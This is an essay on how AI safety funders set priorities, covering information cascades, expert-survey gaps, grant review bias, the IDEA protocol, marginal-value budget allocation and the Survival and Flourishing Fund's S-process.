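The 1992 paper assumes that B tosses a coin when its findings conflict with A's choice. The herd then ends up wrong about 24.7% of the time, because C can't tell whether B's findings agreed with A's choice or B tossed a coin. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), points out that B helps everyone else if it is slightly overconfident in its own findings. It then always follows them instead of tossing a coin, so its choice reveals what it found.

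The trap depends on funders seeing one another's decisions but not the reasons for them. If each could also see what the others had found, the evidence would keep growing and late funders would almost certainly be right. Yes-or-no choices make the problem worse because they hide how much doubt a funder has. If a funder gives $1 million when it could have given $10 million, later funders can take its apparent doubt into account.

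Real funders also have a reason not to follow one another. In the model, the tenth funder to enter a good subfield gains as much as the first. But a real funder that cares about neglectedness might see nine others there and go elsewhere, even if it agrees with them about the subfield's importance.

People, including professionals, do ignore their own information. The 2021 review cites a field experiment in which traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices. It also cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. Other funders could reject an AI safety organisation in the same way if it has no grant from Coefficient Giving. They may assume that Coefficient Giving's staff found a flaw, when in some cases the staff haven't had time to look.

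### When seeing other people's answers helps

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders the authorities registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest.

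Seeing other people's estimates greatly narrowed the spread, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The students nevertheless became more confident. An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain the result:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their answers

Suppose three experts answer 60, 90 and 120, and the truth is 105. Their average is 90, and the identity gives 825 − 600 = 225. After seeing one another's answers, they say 80, 90 and 100. The average is still 90, and the identity gives about 292 − 67 = 225. The individual answers are closer to the truth on average, but the group's answer is no more accurate. The range of answers also no longer includes the truth, so a funder who saw only the second set would be more confident despite having less reason to be.

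Becker (2018) argues in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. He and his colleagues ran an experiment with 1,360 participants, who estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Most worked in networks of 40. After their first estimates, they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and had two chances to revise their own.

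When everyone had the same number of connections, the group average's error fell by 10% and individuals' error fell by 23%. The group average did not improve significantly in control groups, where people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Becker's explanation, which resembles Dalkey's for the Delphi method, is that people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, and so pulled the others' answers towards the truth.

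Other networks had one central person, chosen at random, whose guesses many of the others could see. These groups moved towards that person's first guess, whether or not it was good. The error in the group's average guess fell by 43% when the central person's guess pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

However, equal influence isn't always better. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in all. Groups whose members had equal influence did better when the first estimates formed a roughly symmetrical bell curve. When most estimates were low and a few were enormous, groups did better if some people had more influence than others, because a plain average gives too much weight to the enormous errors.

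Estimates of AI risk and of a grant's value may well be lopsided in this way, since experts can disagree by a factor of a hundred. But there are ways to deal with that without putting anyone in charge, such as using the median instead of the plain average. In the Zurich experiment, the first guesses about the number of murders had a plain average of 838 and a median of 170, while the true figure was 198.

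Discussion can help more than an exchange of numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), 5,180 people at a live event answered general-knowledge questions alone, then agreed on answers to half of them in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first answers. A second chance to answer accounted for little of this, because accuracy improved by less than 3% on questions the groups hadn't discussed.

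Members of each group moved closer together, as they had in Zurich, but the groups moved further apart. Averaging across groups therefore still cancelled out errors. In a smaller follow-up, participants said they had reached agreement mostly by sharing arguments. RAND's students, by contrast, gained nothing from reading one another's reasons. Talking face to face may work better because people can ask questions, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

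These results suggest that exchange is most likely to help when people commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's, can explain their reasons, and work in several separate groups. It usually also helps if nobody has far more influence than the others. A Delphi panel provides some of these conditions, but a large funder that announces a grant before anyone else has studied the subfield provides none. The announcement also comes in the middle of a sequence of decisions, and Frey and van de Rijt find in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* that influence does harm in that setting.

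### Reviewers who see one another's scores

Grant review is closer to the choices that AI safety funders face, because nobody can look up the right answer. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in two real grant competitions at a US medical school. The 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals, and most reviewers then saw a range of scores attributed to other experts. The scores contained no information about the proposals, because the researchers had made them up.

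Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by an average of 0.73 points, on scales that ran up to 8 or 9. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by an average of 0.46. Reviewers in a small control group, who saw their own scores again, did not change them. This gap between cuts and raises was smaller for proposals with middling first scores, the only ones that could receive either kind of feedback.

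Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 7 and another gives it 3. If each sees the other's score and moves by the average amount, the scores become 6.27 and 3.46, and the mean falls from 5 to about 4.87. A proposal that both reviewers scored 5 would stay at 5 and now rank higher. This small effect puts proposals that divide experts at a disadvantage.

The reviewers' reaction may have been reasonable rather than biased. Franzoni and colleagues found that experts' doubts tend to be more reliable than their enthusiasm, so a reviewer might assume that a harsher colleague had noticed a real problem. But when Lane and colleagues asked for explanations, the reviewers who had seen lower scores, which were invented, mostly listed weaknesses in the proposal. They had apparently looked for faults to justify those scores.

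Funding agencies can penalise disputed ideas even if reviewers never see one another's scores, because they usually rank proposals by average score. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. In AI safety, verifiable architectures split the IAPS respondents, so they would be at risk from both averaging and copying. Just seeing one another's scores might have led the respondents to agree on a middling rating.

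### One very large funder

Coefficient Giving is in roughly the position of Becker's central person. A measure from economics shows how concentrated funding is: square each funder's share of the total, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. Ten equal funders would give 10. The seven main philanthropic funders give an estimated 1.7 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on one organisation, but its philanthropic funding is still about as concentrated as it would be with fewer than three equal funders. The estimates are rough and leave out governments and the companies' own spending.

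Funding can be concentrated without herding. If one funder supplies most of the money, its preferences determine most of the spending even if nobody copies it. Its staff may also disagree with one another, and they have some room to act on their own views.

Herding begins when others treat the large funder's choices as evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a leader with only a slight advantage can make herding worse. Suppose the leader, funder A, is right 72% of the time, the others are right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this. The others then all follow A, even when their own findings disagree, so the herd is wrong whenever A is wrong, which is 28% of the time. The ordinary herd is wrong 15.5% of the time, and A would have to be right about 84.5% of the time to match that.

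A funder with a large research staff might be that good on some topics. It would still help if the others decided before hearing from it. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

### Signs of herding in AI safety

If AI safety researchers copy one another, some subfields should grow or shrink without new results to explain the change. Checking this would require data on each subfield's share of people, papers and grants over several years. Arb Research has reviewed technical safety research three years in a row, but some of its staff estimates are as wide as 10 to 50 people, which could hide a large shift. Its reviewers also say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so they may miss people working in unusual directions. Coefficient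 Giving, the field's main funder, paid for the review. That doesn't make the review unreliable, but the field would be better off if its main funder didn't also pay for its surveys.

A subfield can be large for reasons other than herding. Iterative alignment is large because AI companies need it to sell their products. Researchers may also move into a subfield because grants are available there, without anyone changing their mind about its importance.

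Dickens gives some first-hand evidence of the pressure to follow others. He writes that his main worry about policy advocacy "comes from deference". Some people he respects think that advocacy backfires by default, and he doesn't understand why. Like funder C, he could see their conclusion but not their evidence. He had evidence of his own, from research suggesting that peaceful protests increase public support, and he recommended advocacy anyway. If others in his position deferred, advocacy could stay underfunded because of what a few respected people once thought. One person's account can't show how often that happens.

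Dickens also gives a reason to doubt that funders of technical research copy one another much. He says many grantmakers are looking for neglected technical ideas, and names four organisations that had recently called for proposals, including the UK's AISI and the Future of Life Institute. These funders are trying to support work that others overlook, though they could still all choose the same neglected area.

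Shared training could make experts think alike even if they never copied one another. Coefficient Giving pays for training and recruitment as well as research, so its view of what matters may reach people before they have chosen a subfield. If every pair of experts' errors has the same correlation r, the average of n experts is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

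If the errors of 50 experts have a pairwise correlation of only 0.2, their average estimate is about as reliable as that of 4.6 independent experts. Adding a thousand more experts from the same background would not raise that number above 5. A funder would learn more from a few people who trained elsewhere, provided they knew enough to judge.

Interpretability is a useful test case because people disagree about whether it has drawn more effort than its results justify. Google DeepMind, for example, scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders after poor practical results. A critic could say that researchers had followed a fashion until somebody checked whether the technique worked. A defender could say that a capable team tested a promising technique and changed course when the results came in, which is how research should work.

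The companies don't seem to have copied one another in their later choices. In the same year that DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic published work on tracing the circuits inside a model and released its tools for others to use, according to Arb Research's list. The IAPS respondents ranked this kind of tracing low, so they were not simply endorsing a popular topic. Their low ranking doesn't show that the topic had received too much money, because they may have thought the existing work was valuable but another $10 million would add little.

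### Copying or the same evidence?

Experts may agree because they have read the same papers. If a new test shows that AI models can help make biological weapons, we should expect many researchers and funders to take up the problem at the same time. They would appear to be copying one another, but each would have a good reason for the decision.

The order of events can help show whether people are copying one another or responding to the same evidence. If interest in a subfield rises after a new result and before any large grant, the result is the more likely cause. If it rises after a large grant with no new result, people are probably following the money or the funder's judgement. The reasons people give can also help. People who have looked into a subfield themselves should be able to name different strengths and weaknesses, while people who are copying tend to cite the same grant or the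 same respected person.

Another test is how easily opinion shifts. If experts copy one another, their shared opinion rests on the findings of the few who decided first, so one modest new finding can reverse it. If a hundred experts have each studied the question themselves, such a finding should change few minds. The test is hard to apply because a finding that looks modest to outsiders may look decisive to people who know the field, as DeepMind's may have.

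Separate panels would give stronger evidence. The 2021 review describes an experiment in which visitors to a website chose songs to download after seeing what earlier visitors had chosen. The researchers ran several copies of the site, and a song's popularity on one was only weakly related to its popularity on another. If separate groups of AI safety experts discussed the same subfields and ranked them very differently, early opinions within each group would probably explain the difference. If the groups agreed, they might be responding to the same evidence, or they might have absorbed the same views before the exercise began.

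A funder could test for copying with a randomised survey. Half the experts would see which subfields the largest funders support before rating each subfield's importance, and the other half would not. If the uninformed half gave a heavily funded subfield an average of 3.2 and the informed half gave it 3.7, the half-point difference would come from knowing what the funders had done. Experts might reasonably raise a rating for that reason, since large funders sometimes know things that others don't. But the higher rating would not be independent support for the funders' decision.

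## Why do unfamiliar areas get left out?

Insider bias and herding distort an area's ratings, but some areas get no usable rating at all. The organisers may leave an area off the list, too few people who know it may take part, or the rating scale may not cover the harm it addresses. A funder who works from the published ranking will probably give such an area nothing, as if experts had judged it worthless.

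### Areas missing from the list

The two largest AI studies both built their lists from existing publications. O'Brien and colleagues at IAPS started from a 2024 review of safety problems in large language models, and the MIT team used a catalogue of earlier frameworks. An unpublished idea could get onto the IAPS list only if one of the about 15 experts consulted suggested it. Most invitations went to people who had published on the listed sub-areas, so an area without papers had no entry and probably no invitee who would argue for it.

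In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents could name missing sub-areas after rating each category, and they proposed 16. The paper doesn't list these proposals, so funders can't look into them, and other respondents had no chance to rate them. There are probably more gaps, because only 53 people answered, they saw the question only for categories they had chosen, and the form had no obvious place for an idea that fitted none of the 20 categories.

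O'Brien and colleagues left out governance on purpose so they could examine one kind of work in detail. A deliberate omission does less harm than an oversight because readers know about it. But readers who see dangerous-capability evaluations ranked near the top still have to remember that the study didn't compare them with work on treaties or legislation.

### Areas with too few raters

O'Brien and colleagues dropped any sub-area with two or fewer ratings for either importance or tractability. That removed 29 of the 105:

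| Category | Sub-areas dropped | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 of 6 | Detecting and reducing bias |
| Ethics | 5 of 5 | Cultural sensitivity, mitigating harmful outputs |
| Privacy | 5 of 5 | Encrypting what goes into and comes out of a model |
| Accountability | 4 of 4 | Auditing, limiting concentrations of power |
| Safety of systems other than language models | 4 of 4 | Robots, image recognition |
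| How language models learn, reason and scale | 4 of 7 | Effects of training on reasoning |
| Tests for specific dangers | 1 of 4 | Tests of automated AI research |

A cut-off makes sense, since an average of two ratings means very little. But with so few respondents, one person could decide whether a sub-area appeared at all. The top-ranked sub-area, on predicting new abilities, had three ratings for importance and would have been left out of the table with one fewer.

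The most striking omission is tests of automated AI research, which measure how well AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. The other three sub-areas in its category came 2nd, 3rd and 5th, with an average promise score of 19.8. If it had scored the same as that average, it would rank 4th. This is only a rough guess, because sub-areas in the same category can differ a lot. For example, the three ranked sub-areas on how language models learn, reason and scale came 1st, 12th and 70th.

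Automated AI research was still a serious concern in 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes the ability to develop AI in its definition of dangerous capabilities, one of the five risks that its panel rated most severe. One panellist hoped that AI control and similar methods could reduce the danger from misaligned systems before AI began to improve itself. The IAPS ranking would have given funders no reason to pay for tests of AI's ability to develop AI.

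Another dropped sub-area was methods for limiting the concentration of power through AI. Nearly a quarter of the MIT panel named power centralization among their top three concerns, so the lack of IAPS ratings is poor evidence that experts think the problem is unimportant.

O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations fairly evenly across the categories but received uneven replies. They suggest that the many machine learning academics among the respondents may have favoured topics popular in that field over privacy and fairness. The survey's introduction may also have put off some people, such as privacy researchers, who could reasonably have thought the survey wasn't meant for them. It asked which technical problems would, if solved, most reduce the risk of harm on the scale of 100 deaths or $10 billion.

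### Harms that don't fit the scale

Surveying more privacy researchers would have solved only part of the problem, because the importance question covered only deaths and economic damage. A respondent who thought AI would destroy people's privacy without killing anyone or costing much had no way to express how bad that would be.

The MIT study had a broader scale, with columns for privacy, civil rights and democracy among its ten areas of harm, but it had the same trouble with AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could suffer and how people should treat them if so. None of the ten areas covered harm to AI systems, and experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". The questions about vulnerability didn't suit the topic either, since all seven kinds of actor and all 14 industries consisted of people and their institutions.

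The 48 experts who claimed knowledge of AI welfare therefore answered different questions. One distinguished the danger that people will mistreat AI systems that can suffer from the danger that they will make harmful decisions because they wrongly believe AI systems can suffer. This expert thought the second more likely, and expected catastrophic mistakes mainly in the 2030s, after the study's five-year period. Another was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that if this was wrong, people might cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Experts had 100 points to spread over five levels of harm, so they could hardly record so small a chance, and the top level covered both that outcome and a million deaths.

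*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* leaves AI welfare out of its main charts and warns readers not to conclude from the low ratings that the risk is unimportant. That warning is right, but the paper doesn't apply it everywhere. It includes AI welfare when it reports that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

Experts might still rate harm to AI systems low on a better scale, because several doubted that current systems can suffer. One called present designs "very probably welfare-irrelevant". The published ratings don't show how much of the low score came from that opinion and how much from confusion about the form. A follow-up could ask separately how likely it is that AI systems can suffer, how much harm people would do to them if they can, and how much harm would follow if people wrongly believed that they can. Saeri and colleagues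 say that their study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. They also suspect that experts could more easily imagine the higher levels of harm from security risks than from slow social changes.

### Should people rate what they don't know?

Having every expert rate everything would avoid empty rows, but people who know nothing about a subject might add errors. Rudan and colleagues studied this in part V of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (2016). About 170 second-year medical students answered ten numerical questions on each of three subjects: their first-year medical course, general knowledge and astronomy. They had 30 seconds per question, and the group's answer was the median response.

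To measure the error on a question, Rudan and colleagues divided the larger of the group's answer and the right answer by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that is twice or half the right one scores 2. They then added up the ten errors. The total depends heavily on the worst answers, so the table also gives the median error and the number of very bad answers, worked out from the published medians:

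| Subject | Median error | Answers wrong by more than ten times | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medicine | 1.5 | 2 | 725 |
| General knowledge | 1.6 | 1 | 38 |
| Astronomy | 19 | 5 | 1,132 |

The students did badly in astronomy, as one would expect. In their own subject they got several answers exactly right, including the number of bones in the body, but their total error was much larger than in general knowledge. Almost all of that error came from two questions. One asked how many red blood cells are in a millilitre of blood. The group said about 8,700, and the researchers gave the right answer as five million. That is roughly the number in a microlitre, a thousandth of a millilitre, so the group's answer was even further off than the researchers reported.

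Rudan and colleagues conclude that the collective knowledge of a group with expertise "should always be very close to the true value". Their own results contradict "always", because a group can be badly wrong within its own field when most members don't know the answer. The second-year students they tested were also not experts. In his 2025 history of the CHNRI method, Rudan makes the stronger claim that including any group other than experts will make the collective answer less accurate. The experiments can't show this, because none of them involved mixing people who knew a subject with people who didn't.

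On a five-point scale, uninformed raters do a different kind of damage, since nobody can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If a share s of the raters know nothing about an area, then:

average rating = (1 − s) × informed average + s × uninformed average

Suppose 40% of raters know nothing about an area and their ratings average 3. If informed raters give the area 4.5, its overall average is 3.9, and if they give it 2, its average is 2.4. The uninformed ratings pull the score towards the middle in both cases. The least familiar areas would have the most uninformed raters, so they would rarely reach the top of the list, however good they were. If a funder pays for only the top ten, an area with a middling score goes unfunded, just like an area with no score.

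Letting people opt out reduces this problem. Rudan and colleagues showed 122 students 20 pairs of celebrities and asked which of each pair was older. When everyone had to choose, the group got 18 pairs right. When students could answer "not sure" or leave a blank, it got 19. The whole improvement came from one pair, Dustin Hoffman and Robert De Niro, for which the group's score rose from 44% to 52%. Rudan and colleagues accept that this may have been due to chance. Few students left blanks, so the group lost little information by letting them opt out. The IAPS respondents could also skip anything they didn't know, but for 29 sub-areas almost all of them did.

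A compromise would be to ask everyone to rate each area and say how well they know it, then publish the results for informed and uninformed raters separately. An area with only two informed raters would stay in the table with a warning beside it.

The MIT study shows that people outside an area don't necessarily overlook it. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th of 24 risks when the whole panel chose its top concerns, but 20th for severity, which was rated only by the 111 experts who claimed to know about that risk. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's expertise may stand out more than they should, or that the experts may have been worried about things the severity scale didn't fully capture. One panellist described overreliance as a slow loss of judgement that is very hard to reverse, and such a loss is difficult to express in deaths or dollars.

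The study's public data may help distinguish between these explanations. If the 111 experts named overreliance as a top concern about as often as the other 161 did, the scale is more likely the cause. If the experts named it much less often, the risk may seem worse to people less familiar with it.

### New ideas in front of reviewers

An unfamiliar idea can be at a disadvantage even when qualified people read it. In their experiment on endocrine disease, Boudreau and colleagues also measured how novel each proposal was, counting it as more novel if it combined medical keywords that had rarely or never appeared together in published research. Reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging new ideas, and found that the reviewers' private interests did not explain it.

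Highly novel proposals may fail more often, so low scores alone don't prove that reviewers are biased against them. But ranking by average score counts against ideas that divide reviewers, and a funder looking for neglected ideas might want to see each proposal's highest ratings as well as its average.

### Disease X and families of viruses

The World Health Organization has tried to plan for threats that haven't been identified yet. It keeps a list of diseases that urgently need research because they could cause epidemics. In 2018, less than two years before COVID-19 appeared, it added "Disease X" to the list. The name stands for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international epidemic, according to *WHO to identify pathogens that could cause future outbreaks and pandemics* in The Indian Practitioner.

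A placeholder like Disease X reminds funders that their list is incomplete. It can also justify paying for general tools, such as vaccine methods that scientists can adapt quickly to a new virus. But it doesn't identify which tools to fund, and COVID-19 spread around the world even though Disease X was on the list.

WHO has since moved from individual diseases to whole families of pathogens. Its *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) reports a review in which more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries considered 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria, which together contain 1,652 pathogens. WHO gave each family its own expert group. Using the same procedure, each group decided whether its family contained any pathogen that could cause an international emergency, and proposed prototype pathogens to represent the family in research. A separate committee then considered all the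 families together.

Studying a prototype pathogen is meant to help scientists respond to an unknown relative. Clinical Services Journal's *Calls for broader research strategy to prepare for the next pandemic* compares well-studied pathogens to the area under a streetlight, and prototypes to a way of widening the light. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, supports the change. COVID-19 provides some evidence that the approach works. Scientists working on MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, had already found a way to stabilise the virus's spike protein, and several of the main COVID-19 vaccines used that method.

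The full framework is too new to have a track record. WHO held consultations in January 2024 partly to clarify how useful general research approaches are compared with developing specific products (*Research response to pathogen X during a pandemic*, 2024). The approach may also suit viruses better than AI risks, because viruses in a family share an ancestor and much of their biology, while two AI risks in the same category may have little in common.

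AI safety funders could more easily copy the way WHO organised its experts. A small group for each category would ensure that someone had looked at every area, and a committee across categories would keep each group from just promoting its own. WHO averaged about seven scientists per group of pathogens. At that ratio, the 20 IAPS categories would need about 140 people, nearly three times as many as answered the survey.

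### Finding the missing ideas and raters

One way to fill gaps in a list is to keep collecting ideas until you get few new ones, as CHNRI organisers do. Rudan reports that each additional expert is less likely to suggest something new, so the list eventually almost stops growing. This happens quickly in a narrow field but may take several hundred experts in a broad one.

Funders can estimate how complete such a list is with a rule that I. J. Good developed from Alan Turing's wartime work on codes:

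chance that the next suggestion is new ≈ ideas that only one person has suggested ÷ all suggestions so far

If experts have made 200 suggestions, and 30 ideas have come from only one person each, the next suggestion has about a 15% chance of being new. With only five such ideas, the chance is 2.5%. If each of the 16 extra directions in the IAPS survey came from a different person, the estimated chance is 100%, which would mean that the search for missing areas had barely begun.

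The rule of stopping when new answers add few ideas works only for people like those who have already answered. *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development* drew on replies from 74 of the 348 experts who were asked for three to five ideas each. Most of the 348 were health scientists. A list from such a group could stop growing and still lack ideas that teachers or economists would have suggested at once. In AI safety, a funder would need to ask people outside the usual organisations, and keep asking until they too had little to add.

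The IAPS team had too little time to find enough raters for neglected areas. They first contacted 470 researchers. In late February 2025, after seeing which categories had few responses, they invited 45 more, and they stopped collecting answers ten days later. At the survey's overall response rate of about 10%, 45 invitations would bring in only four or five people. Finding three new raters for each of the five empty categories would have taken about 150 invitations, and three ratings per category would still have been very few. Inviting specialists in these areas at the start, and paying them, would probably have worked better.

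The MIT team had far more raters, but even 48 of them couldn't produce a usable rating for AI welfare because the scale left out the harm they were supposed to judge. Pilot testers from neglected fields might have caught the problem before the survey began.

Another remedy is to score neglect directly. In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated areas of AI research on how neglected they were and how much they would help humanity survive advanced AI. He thought fairness and accountability would help more than several popular alignment topics. The later IAPS survey had too few raters to rank either area. Critch's scores were one person's opinion and are now out of date, and other researchers disagreed with him about which areas would help. But separate scores at least let readers see whether they disagree with him about an area's value or about how much work it was already getting.

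To get a neglect score, an area still has to be on the list, and its rater has to know what work exists in it. Funders can't count on either for the least familiar areas, which is an argument for reserving some money for work that has no rating yet.

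## What would a sounder process look like?

None of the methods described so far deals with favouritism, copying and missing areas all at once, but each has parts worth keeping. A funder could put them together like this:

1. Fix the budget, the deadline and the harms that count.
2. Ask for options openly, including from people outside the usual organisations.
3. Have insiders and informed outsiders score each option in private.
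4. Let them exchange reasons, then score again in private.
5. Publish the scores from both rounds and the disagreements that remain.
6. Repeat the calculation with different weights for different harms.
7. Divide the money according to what the next dollar would do in each area, and hold some back for areas that nobody can score yet.
8. Review the result on a date set in advance, against forecasts the raters made at the start.

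Nobody seems to have run the whole procedure for AI safety. Most steps have some supporting evidence, but it comes largely from studies in other fields that tested one step at a time.

### Before anyone scores

The sum and deadline in the IAPS questions probably affected the ranking, so a funder should give raters its own sum and deadline and tell them which harms it wants to reduce.

The sum may change, however. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Many AI safety donors hold their wealth in AI companies, so their budgets would shrink too. Raters should say what an area could do with several different sums, so that the funder doesn't have to start again if its budget changes.

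Raters also need a manageable amount of work. Suppose the open call produces 40 areas, and the funder wants ten insiders and ten outsiders to score each one. That makes 800 assessments, or ten each for 80 people. The funder should assign the areas instead of letting people choose, since free choice left 29 of the IAPS sub-areas without enough ratings. If each person works six hours at $150 an hour, the panel costs $72,000, less than a thousandth of a $100 million budget.

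Scores from insiders and outsiders should stay separate, so that the funder can see where the two groups disagree.

### Discussing without having to agree

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and other researchers in Australia developed, is a good model for the two rounds of scoring. Each person looks into a question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible answers, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within their range. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses them with a facilitator, who tries to find out whether people have read the question differently or know things that others don't. Everyone answers again in private, and the organisers average the second set.

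In a classic Delphi study, panellists only exchange written comments. IDEA lets them talk, as the groups did in Navajas and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has to agree to a group answer. With 80 raters, a funder could run eight separate groups of ten and average their results. If one group followed its most confident member, the other seven would be unaffected.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which predicted 14 physical and biological events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled group answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. Some of that improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which was also a problem in the MIT-led study.

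A related project, repliCATS, used a version of IDEA to predict whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process* (Hannah Fraser and colleagues, 2023) reports that the groups classified 84% of the findings correctly in a validation study.

Like the Delphi experiments, both tests used questions whose answers could be checked later. They are good evidence that IDEA would help a panel predict whether a monitoring method will work next year, but weaker evidence that it would help with long-term questions.

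The funder should publish the scores from both rounds. The entry for an area might show that insiders gave it 4.3 and outsiders 3.1, that the gap halved after discussion, and that the area reached the top ten under three of four sets of harm weights. It should also include the best argument on each side. Another funder could then reach a different decision from the same evidence.

### From scores to a budget

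To divide its money across areas, a funder needs to know how quickly the value of extra money falls as an area receives more, as well as how the areas rank. A ranking alone isn't enough to choose between giving everything to the area ranked first and spreading the money over the top ten.

Suppose the value of the next million dollars in an area is:

marginal value = a ÷ (k + x)

Here a is the area's importance, k is the money already there and x is the new money, both in millions of dollars. A funder has $15 million for three invented areas:

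| Area | a | k | Value of the next million now | New money | Value of the next million afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | $0 | 0.25 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | $8M | 0.33 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | $7M | 0.33 |

The funder gives to C first, because the first dollars do the most good there. Once C has received about $1.7 million, the value of the next million there has fallen to 0.60, the same as in B, so the funder starts giving to both. It keeps the marginal values of B and C equal until the money runs out. B ends up with $8 million and C with $7 million.

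Area A is the most important, but the funder gives it nothing because A already has $40 million and another million would achieve less there than in B or C. The funder would start giving to A only if its own budget were more than $25 million.

With this formula, the total value of the new money in an area is a × ln((k + x) ÷ k). The split of 0, 8 and 7 is worth about 7.0. Dividing the money in proportion to importance would be worth 5.8, or 17% less. Giving it all to A, as someone might after reading a ranking by importance, would be worth 3.2.

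Raters can supply these curves themselves. The funder chooses a familiar grant as a benchmark and asks how the next million in an area would compare with it, both now and after the area has received some new money. Suppose a rater says 0.8 now and 0.4 after another $5 million. Then:

k = 5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.8 − 0.4) = 5

a = 0.8 × 5 = 4

These are the figures for area C. If the funder knows that C actually receives $20 million, either the rater has overlooked some of the funding or the money is less relevant than it looks, and the funder can ask which. It can then take the median curve for each area and calculate the budget twice, once with the insiders' answers and once with the outsiders'.

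### What if the estimates are wrong?

The best split can change a lot if the funder misjudges a or k, or if its budget changes:

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | $0 | $8M | $7M |
| A is twice as important (a = 20) | $6.7M | $4M | $4.3M |
| Only half of A's existing money is relevant (k = 20) | $5M | $5M | $5M |
| C already has $10 million more than the funder thought (k = 15) | $0 | $14M | $1M |
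| The new budget is only $3 million | $0 | $0.8M | $2.2M |
| The new budget is $45 million | $10M | $20M | $15M |

The second row could come from a different moral view. If A deals with extinction risk and the funder decides to give future people more weight, A's importance might easily double. Running the calculation with several sets of weights shows which areas would get money under all of them.

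The mistakes do less harm than the table suggests. If A is really twice as important and the funder sticks with 0, 8 and 7, it loses about 7% of the value it could have achieved. The loss is about 5% if half of A's money is irrelevant, and 8% if C already has the extra $10 million. Near the best split, a dollar does almost as much good in one area as in another, so moving some of the money makes little difference. But if work in C turns out to be worthless, the funder loses 36%. Checking whether an area's research can work at all is therefore more useful than arguing over whether its importance is 6 or 7.

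The formula also assumes that the first dollar does the most good, which may be false in subfields such as confidential computing. If an area needs $50 million before anything works, a funder who allocates money in small steps will never start funding it. The funder has to instead compare the whole $50 million programme with everything else that $50 million could buy.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses curves like these to fund AI safety organisations, though it applies them to individual applicants instead of subfields. It uses this method, called the S-process (short for "simulation process"), mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Recommenders read the applications and, for each one they want to fund, state how much good the first dollar would do and how the value of each additional dollar falls as the grant grows. They read one another's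 notes, discuss the cases where they disagree most, and revise their curves.

Tallinn then draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct more of his money. The software simulates the recommenders taking turns, each giving $1,000 to the applicant they currently value most. An applicant's marginal value falls each time it receives money, whoever gave it. Tallinn can adjust the results at the end.

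The 2025 round had twelve recommenders in three tracks and recommended $34.33 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Freedom Track looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and the Fairness Track for ways to help disadvantaged people. A simulated recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, used the average of everyone's curves. These four organisations show how differently the money could arrive:

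| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI, a technical research group | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

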